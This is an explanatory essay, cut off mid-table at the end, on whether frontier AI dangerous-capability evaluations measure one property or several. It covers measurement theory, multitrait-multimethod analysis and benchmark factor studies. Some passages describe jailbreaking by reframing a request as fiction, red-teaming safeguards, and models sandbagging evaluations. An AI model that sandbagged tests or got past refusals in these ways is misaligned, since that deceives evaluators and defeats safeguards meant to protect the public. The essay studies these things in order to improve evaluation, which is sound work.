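# Is a Frontier AI Model's Dangerous Capability One Property or Several? Benchmarks, Red-Teaming, Fine-Tuning and Monitoring Compared

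## What is a dangerous capability, and how is it tested?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The skills that make them useful to a biologist or a programmer can also help someone grow a pathogen or break into a power company's network. The companies that build these models therefore test them for dangerous capabilities, mostly before release. Many companies use the results to assign the model a capability level in each area of risk, which determines the protections it must have. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

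The evidence for such a level comes from exam-style questions, from experts who try to coax harmful help out of the model, and from training the model further to see what it can then do. Developers also run experiments with human volunteers and monitor how customers use models already on the market. One level per hazard makes sense if all of these methods measure the same thing. If they don't, a model could score high on one kind of test and low on another, and its level would depend on which kind the developer weighed most. If the level is too low, a hazardous model is released with too little protection, while a level that is too high keeps a useful tool from people who defend networks or develop vaccines.

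### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or can help a person do, that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing and restricting its models, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Suppose a model can write a working procedure for growing a dangerous bacterium but refuses when a user asks for it. The model still has the capability. The refusal shows its propensity, which is how readily a model does something it is able to do. If the user then rewrites the request as a scene in a novel and the model complies, its propensity to help depends on the wording, even though its knowledge of microbiology hasn't changed.

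Developers train models to refuse such requests. This training is a safeguard, a measure that limits what users get from a model. Other safeguards filter the model's inputs and outputs or check who holds an account. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, uses the word for measures that prevent misuse. OpenAI also plans safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm on its own, without a malicious user.

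Risk depends on a model's capability, but also on who wants to do harm, what else they need and which safeguards stand in their way. A perfect recipe is of little use to someone without a laboratory. OpenAI distinguishes risk from capability and points out that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. A company can strengthen the safeguards and leave the model's knowledge unchanged.

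In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. He pictures a ladder and a gate, where the gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, training or equipment, and a model adds a few more. The same help could be enough for a trained virologist to cause harm but fall far short for a novice. On this view, whether a capability is dangerous depends on both the model and the actor, so testers have to choose an actor before they can measure it.

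Some definitions of capability take refusals into account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) separates "maximal capability evaluations", which test the upper limit of what a model can do before guardrails are added, from "safeguard evaluations", which test for harmful capabilities once the guardrails are in place. In safeguard evaluations, "capabilities" means what a user can still get from the model despite its refusals. It is safer to define capability as ability alone, because one clever prompt can get around a refusal.

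To measure ability alone, testers try to bring out a model's best performance with better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training, a process called elicitation. Many also use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer trains to comply with requests so that refusals don't hide what it can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, uses the term "low-refusal models" for much the same thing. It argues for them because ordinary safety training masks abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through basic retraining or through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. A helpful-only model might still underperform on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and its propensity would then hide its capability with no refusal to alert the testers.

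### The main hazard domains

OpenAI tracks three domains, and most of the testing in the field falls within them.

Biological and chemical weapons are a concern because a model could let people with only basic training make a known agent, or help an expert develop a new one. Testers can't have volunteers make a weapon, so they divide the work into stages and examine each one. OpenAI uses five: ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing enough of the agent), formulation and release. The Frontier Model Forum, in a brief on biological evaluations, also distinguishes tests of whether a model can supply the knowledge for a step from tests of whether it can carry out the step itself, for example by running laboratory processes automatically.

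In cybersecurity, the worry is that a model could find unknown flaws in software, write code to exploit them and combine these steps into an attack with little human direction. This work is entirely digital, so tests can be much more realistic than in biology. But many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text, and the Forum notes that these cover only limited aspects of real attacks.

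The third domain is automated AI research. A model that can do the work of research engineers could speed up the development of its successors until human oversight can't keep up. The harm is indirect, and so are the tests, which use software and research-engineering tasks and often compare the model's results with those of human experts.

The baselines differ between domains. OpenAI judges help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, but help with AI research against what its own researchers could do in 2024. Its list of domains also partly reflects what people can test. OpenAI tracks a hazard only if, among other things, it can build or adopt evaluations whose results closely match the potential for harm. Nuclear weapons are on a secondary list, in part because outsiders can't fully study them without classified information. The evaluation requirement is reasonable,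 but the close link it requires between test scores and potential harm is the hardest thing to establish.

### Five ways of testing

Benchmark scoring is the cheapest method. The tester gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marks the answers automatically, and calculates the share that are right. LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions; the Virology Capabilities Test has 322, which PhD-level virologists wrote about problems that come up in the laboratory. Other benchmarks use practical tasks, such as fixing a real software bug. Testers can score almost any version of a model, including unfinished ones, but they need to check whether a low score means the model couldn't answer or wouldn't. They use the result as a baseline and compare it with the scores of earlier models or human experts. Some benchmarks count refusals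 of harmful requests instead of measuring capability.

In red-teaming, specialists in fields such as virology or hacking play the part of an attacker, following up on the model's answers and changing their approach when it refuses. If they work with a helpful-only model, they are exploring its ability, and the result is largely expert judgment about, for example, how well it plans an experiment or whether it can tell a good idea from a bad one. If they work with the product as customers will get it, they are attacking its safeguards, and they count how often they get past them. Some companies automate part of this work with software that generates and varies large numbers of attacks. A successful attack proves that at least one route to the harmful output exists, but a failure proves much less, because another team with more time or different knowledge might have succeeded.

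Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Testers use fine-tuning to remove refusals, and sometimes also to make the model more capable in the hazardous subject. They then give the altered copy the same kinds of task as before and measure any gain. The result estimates what someone who can retrain the model could do with it, so it matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights or fears their theft. OpenAI says testers should match their effort to an attacker's access, for example by fine-tuning the model if the company is going to release its weights.

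A human uplift trial measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers typically split volunteers at random into two groups, give one the model and the other only an internet search engine, and compare how well they do the same work, either on paper or at a laboratory bench. The meaning of the difference depends on whether the model is a helpful-only version or the public product, and on what tools the comparison group has. Many search engines now display AI-written answers, so volunteers using them have more help than they would have had in 2021, and a model will appear to add less.

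The last practice, deployment monitoring, starts once people are using the model. Automated classifiers and human investigators search real use for signs of misuse, and they count things such as suspicious requests and the accounts behind them. The model runs with all its safeguards on, and no tester sets its tasks. Developers treat monitoring chiefly as a safeguard. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes it as one of several layers of protection and says that it monitors frontier models in most settings, inside the company and out. The Frontier Model Forum excludes monitoring for harm from its report on capability assessments, but it expects that testers will learn something about capability by observing earlier models in use, especially when the model has a new kind of ability.

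| Practice | Version tested | Who pushes the model, and how hard | What counts as success | Which way the result tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | Any version, ideally with few refusals | A fixed script; little or no adaptation | Correct answers or completed tasks | Low if the model refuses or the prompts are poor; high if test questions leaked into training or exam skill doesn't carry over to practice |
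| Expert red-teaming | Helpful-only model, or the product with safeguards | Specialists who adapt to each answer, for as long as their time lasts | Harmful help obtained, or an expert's rating of it | Low, because a small team misses routes that others would find |
| Automated red-teaming | Usually the product with safeguards | Software that tries many attacks | Outputs that a grader marks as harmful | Low for attacks of an unfamiliar kind; high if the grader takes useless answers for harmful ones |
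| Fine-tuning | A retrained copy with altered weights | Engineers with data and computing power | Gain over the original model | High for attackers who can't retrain the model; low if attackers have better data or more computing power than the testers |
| Human uplift trial | Helpful-only model or public product | Volunteers, often novices, within a time limit | Gap between people with and without the model | Low if the trial is too small to detect a gap; high if the organisers supply laboratories, materials and a clear goal |
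| Deployment monitoring | The product with all safeguards | Real users, few of them skilled attackers | Misuse that the developer detects | Low for ability, because safeguards hold the model back and some misuse goes unseen |

### What can change a result besides the model

A result from any of these practices depends on the model, the system around it, the elicitation method, the scoring rule and the attacker the testers have in mind. Changing any of the last four can change the result even when the model's weights stay the same.

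A model with internet access and a place to run code will do better on many tasks than the same model without them. Scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools and lets it work through many steps, keep improving after the model's release, so a model that fails a test today may pass it next year. Better elicitation can also lead a model to pass a test it once failed, so OpenAI treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

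Scoring rules can greatly change a test's result. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, which testers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.05, the same model scores 5% with one attempt, about 23% with five and over 99% with a hundred. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, asks which number of attempts best fits an attacker's time and money. That question has no general answer, because the best number also depends on the task. A hacker can run a hundred exploits and see which one works, but a novice with a hundred laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one is good, so the single-attempt score is probably more realistic for the novice.

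The last element is the attacker, which testers often describe least. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by April 2026. The policy of Magic, an AI coding company, is unusually exact. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Amazon describes its biological attacker only as "a non-subject matter expert". Cohere and Nvidia describe no particular attacker in either domain Zhang examined, offensive cyber operations or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang concludes that capability evaluations "do not produce context-free measurements". The differences between the policies support this conclusion, because two careful laboratories could test identical weights against different attackers and publish different results without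 either making a mistake.

### From results to a level

The Frontier Model Forum sorts assessments by the kind of argument their results support, and names three common kinds.

In a relative capability assessment, which takes days, developers compare a new model with one they have already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model they judged safe enough to release, they infer that it is safe enough too. The Forum advises developers to choose tests that correlate strongly with broader abilities, such as mathematical and scientific reasoning, so that they can draw conclusions about hazardous subjects without testing each one exhaustively. This works only if general and hazardous abilities rise together, and the Forum warns that a model can improve in a narrow, risky area while its general scores hardly change.

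In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as competence at laboratory work. Testers then use benchmarks, red-teaming and sometimes controlled trials to check whether the model supplies that skill. This takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. The assessment can mislead if the experts pick the wrong bottleneck, because a model that is no help in devising new pathogens may still greatly help someone obtain or grow an existing one.

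Threat simulation assessments avoid that problem by having people or AI agents work through a large part of an attack from end to end, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous parts. The Forum calls this approach the most realistic but also extremely expensive, and says developers can't repeat it for every model.

As a model gets more capable, a developer generally moves from the argument that takes less work to the one that takes more, although in practice the assessments often overlap. OpenAI's procedure is similar. Every model covered by the framework takes a set of automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. A committee of company leaders can then order "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, to check the results. The committee weighs all the evidence and recommends whether the model has crossed a threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards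 Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI is looking to change the framework. However, the company still used the framework's levels for Astra.

Both schemes use resource-intensive evaluations to correct the results of less demanding ones. OpenAI uses deep dives to validate its automated tests, and the Forum suggests that developers use simulations, where they have them, to decide what score on a bottleneck test should cause concern. A laboratory trial can set the pass mark for a list of virology questions only if success in the trial correlates with success on the questions, at least for models near the threshold.

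## What would it mean for a dangerous capability to be one property?

A correlation between success in a laboratory trial and success on virology questions wouldn't prove that both tests measure a capacity for biological harm. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so scores on two tests can be correlated simply because both rise with model size. "One property" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that one ability underlies every hazard, that one ability underlies the results of every method of testing a given hazard, or only that the methods rank models in the same order.

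### One trait, one trait per hazard, or one ranking

The strongest claim is that a single latent trait underlies all hazard domains. A latent trait is a quantity that researchers can't observe directly, so they infer it from the scores they believe it causes. If one such trait underlay help with pathogens, hacking and automated AI research, a model's score in any of these would predict its scores in the others well. The claim would gain support if scores rose and fell together across many models, whatever the evaluation method. This wouldn't settle the question, because *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size.

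An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could train two versions of a model, one of them without any virology papers. If that version did much worse in biology but just as well in cybersecurity, the two abilities would have at least partly different causes. A model that was strong at hacking and weak at biology on every kind of test would also be evidence against a single trait. Even if the results supported a single trait, it might be ordinary competence at science and programming rather than anything specifically dangerous.

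A more modest claim is that all the methods within a domain measure one trait. Multiple-choice questions, red-teaming and human trials in biology would then be imperfect measures of one ability, while hacking could be a separate ability. A developer roughly assumes this when it reports one level per hazard. The claim gains support if different kinds of biology test agree with each other more than a biology quiz agrees with a cybersecurity quiz. It is weaker if the biology tests disagree even though each gives stable results and all of them use the same version of the model, whether that is the one with refusals or the one without.

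The weakest claim is that the methods rank models in the same order even though their numbers differ. Take three imaginary models that score 40%, 60% and 80% on a set of questions, while expert red-teamers get usable help from them in 2%, 3% and 30% of attempts. The order is the same, but the gaps are very different. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, explains why this is normal. Interpreting a score takes two inferences, first about what the test measured and then about how that relates to the real ability people care about. After both, a higher score can still be evidence that a model is better, but the size of the difference usually doesn't show how much better, just as getting six maths questions right out of ten instead of four doesn't make someone 50% better at maths.

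Knowing the order of the models may be enough to assign capability levels. A level is a category with a cutoff, so if a laboratory trial puts the third imaginary model above the cutoff and the second below it, the developer can set the pass mark on the questions somewhere between 60% and 80%. The developer can't say that the third model is ten times as dangerous as the second, but doesn't need to know that to assign a level.

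Rank agreement can look better than it is. The usual measure is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose two methods agree on the seven weakest of ten models but rank the top three in reverse order. The coefficient is 1 − 48/990, or about 0.95, even though the methods disagree about the top three, which are probably the only models whose level is in doubt. A shared ranking also doesn't establish a shared trait, since two separate abilities that both grow with model size would produce one too.

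### Four views of what a test measures

People who disagree about whether tests measure one thing often disagree about what it is for a test to measure anything. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the strictest answer in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). His view, operationalism, defines a concept by the operations used to measure it. On this view, length measured by rod and length measured by light signal are two concepts, and strictly they should have two names. Likewise, "biological capability by quiz" and "biological capability by red-teaming" would be different concepts, and assigning both a single level would be a mistake of language. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske quote Bridgman's rule in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), but depart from it.

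Some recent definitions in machine learning come close to this. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour with its own metric. A model has the capability if its average score, over given sets of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. Testers who change the metric are testing a different capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) depends less on any particular benchmark and defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. One failed question then proves little, since the wording may have been ambiguous or the software may have misread the answer.

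The trouble with strict operationalism is that a test can never be wrong about its subject. If "biological capability" just means the score on 322 virology questions, nobody can sensibly ask whether the questions miss something important. Developers also need to predict what attackers will do in situations that no test has covered. An operationalist can reply that researchers should record which tests predict which outcomes, and treat two measures as one when they behave the same. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, answer that treating them as one is accurate only if the tests correlate so highly that neither has reliable variation of its own. A quiz and a laboratory trial are unlikely to meet that standard. Bridgman's rule of giving two methods separate names until someone shows that they agree still works well as a default.

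Cronbach and Meehl defend the latent-trait view. They use the word "construct" for a postulated attribute that is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. No single outcome defines the attribute, so researchers have to argue for validity from many kinds of evidence. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Of the two, only anxiety explains the further findings that the test correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

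A construct can even be used to correct the evidence that first suggested it. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch, but it also gave more consistent readings and fitted better with other physical measurements, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why. When touch and the thermometer disagree, we now trust the thermometer. A virology quiz might similarly start as a rough substitute for expert opinion and become the better measure, but it would need evidence to justify that trust, which most AI safety tests lack. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates. They warn that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

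Critics have called latent traits speculation. When two tests that should agree don't, a defender of the trait can blame either test or the definition of the trait, and Cronbach and Meehl admit that a single unexpected correlation can't show which is at fault. This seems to mean that no result could disprove the trait. They reply that a whole pattern of correlations rules out rival explanations one by one, and may suggest splitting the trait into more meaningful parts.

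The third view starts from an old idea in the philosophy of ability, that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Philosophers have adapted this conditional analysis to machine learning. On their account, a model has an ability if, under some set of test conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", which means only that the task is the best explanation of its output. Testers can check whether a model is "trying" from outside by seeing whether the output changes when they alter a detail that should change the answer, and stays the same when they alter only the wording. A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it will also print 57 for 24 + 34, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

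This account fits the distinction between capability and propensity well. Refusal training mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task, and has little effect on how often those attempts succeed. Prompts, tools and sampling settings are test conditions, so two methods can produce different scores for the same ability. A fair comparison may even require giving each model the prompts that work best for it. The account doesn't make the methods equivalent, though, because testers must still decide what counts as success. A quiz that requires the right multiple-choice answer and a red-team exercise that requires a workable plan test different tasks, and a model may be able to do only one of them.

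The hard case is a model whose refusal training is so perfect that no prompt could lead it to attempt a harmful task. Perhaps the model would succeed if it tried, but an attacker could not use that ability. Defenders can amend the account by requiring that the model have some real probability of producing a successful output. That handles the imaginary case, but in practice testers can't try every prompt, so they can't prove that an ability is missing. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model needs training to acquire, but the line between them depends on how thoroughly testers have searched.

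Annemarie Mol, a Dutch philosopher and ethnographer, offers a fourth view in *The Body Multiple* (2002), a study of how a hospital deals with atherosclerosis, the disease that narrows arteries. In the clinic, the disease is pain when walking, which the patient has to be able to describe. In the pathology laboratory, it is a thickened vessel wall, seen in a slice of artery under a microscope. Mol argues that each practice produces its own version of the disease, rather than revealing part of a disease that exists apart from them. Staff then have to coordinate the versions, for instance when a patient's blood-pressure readings are poor but walking doesn't hurt.

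One objection to Mol's view is that the artery was narrow before anyone examined it, just as a model's weights are the same whichever test it takes. Another is that if every practice has its own disease, one practice's findings seem unable to correct another's. A defender of Mol can answer that the versions constrain each other because doctors constantly compare them and change treatment as a result. Her view is still little help in judging whether a model could help someone cause harm, but it explains well how a company arrives at a capability level. When a company committee receives a high quiz score and a weak red-team result, the level it assigns depends on which it trusts more.

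### Separating the trait from the method

The latent-trait view has a major advantage over its rivals here because it predicts a pattern of correlations, so it can be shown wrong if the pattern doesn't appear. Cronbach and Meehl wanted to judge a construct by its place in a web of such predictions, which they called the nomological network. Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that this idea was useful in theory but included no methodology, and that Campbell and Fiske developed their matrix partly to provide one.

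They begin from the observation that every test combines a trait with a method. A multiple-choice virology test measures knowledge of virology, but also skill at picking one of several options. The part of the score that comes from the procedure is a method effect, and nobody can isolate it with a single trait or a single method. Their procedure, with AI models in place of people, goes like this:

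1. Choose at least two traits and at least two methods, and make the methods as different from each other as possible.
2. Measure every trait by every method on the same set of models.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of scores, and put the results in a table. Where possible, include each test's reliability, which is its correlation with a repeat of itself.
4. Sort the correlations by whether the two tests share a trait, a method or neither.

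Campbell and Fiske then apply four checks. First, tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, which they call convergent validity. Second, those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods researchers use. This check needs at least three traits, because two give no pattern to compare. The last three checks concern discriminant validity, the ability of tests to tell different traits apart.

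Here is an example with two hazards and two methods. All the numbers are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Biology, multiple choice | Cyber, multiple choice | Biology, red-teaming | Cyber, red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Cyber, multiple choice | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Biology, red-teaming | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.90) | |
| Cyber, red-teaming | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.75 | (0.90) |

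The two biology tests correlate at only 0.35, and so do the two cyber tests. Tests of different hazards correlate at 0.75 when they use the same method. A model's biology quiz score therefore predicts its cyber quiz score much better than it predicts what biologists will elicit from the model in conversation.

A simple model shows how much more scores depend on the method than on the hazard. It treats each score as the sum of four independent parts: one common to all four tests, one for the hazard, one for the method and a remainder. If each score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests equals the variance of the parts they share. Tests with neither hazard nor method in common correlate at 0.30, so the common part is 0.30. Sharing a hazard raises the correlation to 0.35, so the hazard contributes 0.05. Sharing a method raises it to 0.75, so the method contributes 0.45. For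 a biology score, then, 30% of the variation is common to all four tests, 5% is specific to biology and 45% is specific to the method. Of the remaining 20%, half is noise and half is specific to the combination of hazard and method.

The common 30% is harder to interpret. It could be general ability or a feature that both methods share, such as the same poor prompts or the same tendency to refuse. Campbell and Fiske met this problem in a study of mechanical and electrical knowledge, where one estimate attributed 61% of the systematic variation to a general factor. They concluded that nobody could interpret the factor without more distinct methods and more independent traits.

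The claims at the start of this section predict different patterns in such a table:

| Claim | Same hazard, different method | Different hazard, same method | Different hazard, different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait for all hazards and methods | High | High | High |
| One trait for each hazard | High | Low | Low |
| Scores mostly track the method | Low | High | Low |
| Methods merely rank models alike | High, for ranks | Could be either | Could be either |

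Method effects as large as the invented ones are common in psychology. In one study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64 when researchers measured both by interview, but at only 0.19 and 0.08 when they measured one by interview and the other by checklist. The interviews alone would have suggested a general attitude to authority. In rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured on an activity wheel, about as highly as each measure correlated with its own repeat, while hunger on the wheel and hunger in an obstruction box correlated at 0.48. Some traits do pass most of the checks. For example, staff ratings of trainee psychologists' assertiveness correlated at 0.71 with teammates' ratings.

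Whether something counts as a trait or as part of the method depends on the tester's purpose. Campbell and Fiske point out that a habit of agreeing with every statement spoils one questionnaire but is what another is designed to measure. In AI testing, refusals can likewise hide the capability being measured or be the behavior being measured. A matrix that compares quiz scores from a helpful-only model with red-teaming results from the public product would mix these two roles, and a low correlation might only mean that the safeguards work.

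Other explanations of a low correlation need checking too. Both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. Unreliable tests also lower correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the other method had a reliability of 0.90 but red-teaming had only 0.50, because a second team often reached a different verdict, an observed correlation of 0.35 would become 0.35/√(0.90 × 0.50), or about 0.52. If both reliabilities were 0.90, it would rise only to 0.39.

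The small number of models is a worse problem. Campbell and Fiske's main data set covered 124 people, and few organisations could put that many AI models through expert red-teaming. With 15 models, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.35 runs from about −0.20 to 0.73, and the interval around 0.75 runs from 0.39 to 0.91. These intervals overlap heavily, so even the large difference in the example would be weak evidence. The real uncertainty is greater because models from one company share data and training methods, so they aren't independent cases. Better statistics won't fully solve this. Marsh et al. report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the more elaborate statistical models researchers now use for these matrices often fail to reach a solution, and that experts disagree on how to specify them.

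It is unclear whether anyone has published a full matrix of this kind for dangerous capabilities. Kearns uses public leaderboard results, which cover many abilities but only one method, benchmark scoring. Campbell and Fiske found that partial matrices like this were much more common than complete ones in psychology too, and warned that they hide how strong method effects are. A study that compares red-teaming with a benchmark on a single hazard covers two methods but only one trait. Putting the two kinds of study side by side helps a little, but only if they use the same models.

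### A cause of the scores or a sum of them

All of this assumes that a capability causes the test results, as temperature causes mercury to expand. Many useful numbers don't cause the measurements they summarize. Statisticians calculate a consumer price index, for example, from the prices of bread and other goods. Those prices needn't correlate at all, so a low correlation between them is no objection to the index.

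Yu and colleagues propose a measure of this second kind for safety testing. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often users make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real conversations, the two categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. The products are about 1 in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference. No hidden trait causes both the refusals and the users' requests, but the measure is useful because someone chose components that matter and a sensible way to combine them.

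A capability level could be either kind of number, and the choice changes what a developer should do when tests disagree. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages. Suppose one model gives adequate help with probability 0.6 at every stage, and another with probability 0.75 at four stages and 0 at the fifth. Both average 0.6. If the scores are noisy readings of one trait, the average is a reasonable estimate and the zero looks like a measurement error. But a novice who needs the model's help at every stage would succeed about 8% of the time with the first model (0.6⁵, if the stages are independent) and never with the second. An expert who needs help with only one of those four stages would do better with the second model.

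The same choice affects comparisons over time. If a level estimates a trait, a developer can replace an expensive human trial with a quiz and still measure the same thing, though less precisely. If the level is an index, dropping the trial changes its meaning, and this year's "High" may not be comparable with last year's.

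## Do benchmark scores point to a single underlying ability?

If a capability level estimates a trait, scores on different tests of that trait should rise and fall together. This is easiest to check with benchmarks, because researchers have scores for hundreds of models. Most researchers who have checked find one large factor that explains much of the variation in scores. They disagree about whether smaller factors also matter. A large factor can also have causes other than a single ability.

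### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A researcher rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. She then computes a weighted sum of each model's scores, using the same weights for every model and choosing the weights that spread the models out most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise she could always increase the spread by using larger weights. The resulting sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that spreads the models out most while having no correlation with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks.

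The first component's share of the total variance shows how well a single number per model summarizes the whole table. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. For five benchmarks, the share is 76% if the correlations are 0.7 and 20% if the benchmarks are unrelated. With correlations of 0.7, the share is 85% for two benchmarks and 71% for 39, so studies with few benchmarks tend to report a higher share.

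Random numbers also produce a first component that is larger than the others. To guard against this, researchers use parallel analysis, in which they generate many random tables of the same size and keep only the components of the real data that are larger than nearly all of their random counterparts. Many also use factor analysis, which separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each one. Its factors estimate latent traits, while a principal component only summarizes the scores.

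### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory assumes that there is an underlying trait. Each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, and the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability increases, and rises faster when the slope is steeper. Researchers fit the abilities, difficulties and slopes to real answers. They can then compare two test-takers who never saw the same question, if other test-takers answered questions from both sets.

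Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same kind of curve for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In its Capabilities Index, each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the formula is:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose an invented benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, α(C − D) is 0.1 × (130 − 140), or −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + e), about 27%. For GPT-5, α(C − D) is +1, which gives about 73%. The same 20-point gain from 170 to 190 would raise the score only from 95% to 99%, because the benchmark is too easy for models at that level.

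### The evidence for one factor

The formula assumes that one number describes each model, an assumption Epoch AI admits is oversimplified. If models had very different strengths, their actual scores would often differ from those the index predicts. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that predicted and actual scores match very well across 39 benchmarks.

The same analysis applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, using only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems). A model that does well on one of these tests therefore tends to do well on the rest. Many models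 had scores for only some of the tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar cases, which may make the scores look more closely related than they are.

The second component is only just larger than chance would produce. It has positive weights for tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title. Epoch AI's author suspects that this reflects Anthropic's priorities. The pattern could also be partly a method effect, because carrying out a long task with tools tests a model differently from answering a question.

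In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The notes to the analysis have these figures reversed, apparently by mistake.) A model's coding score therefore predicts its mathematics score almost as well as another mathematics score would. Some pairs had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

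In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found one large factor, using a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance and was strongly related to every benchmark.

However, popular benchmarks may correlate because they resemble each other. Epoch AI suggests checking whether a benchmark that measures something unusual still correlates with the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this by adapting three psychological tests for AI models. The average score on all three correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but one of the tests, which asks models to complete a pattern of shapes in an image, correlated at only 0.09. They tested only ten models, and even if the 0.09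 figure used all ten, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.57 to 0.68. The result is a reason to try more unusual tests, but it's far too imprecise to show that visual reasoning is separate from general ability.

All of these correlations come from benchmarks, and none from red-teaming or human trials. The general factor may therefore include some skill at short, clearly defined tasks that are easy to mark automatically. That skill wouldn't necessarily help a person trying to grow a pathogen.

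### Old and new models in one table

Pooling models from different years can create a strong correlation where there would otherwise be none. Here are six imaginary models with their scores on a biology test and a hacking test:

| Model | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 20 | 30 |
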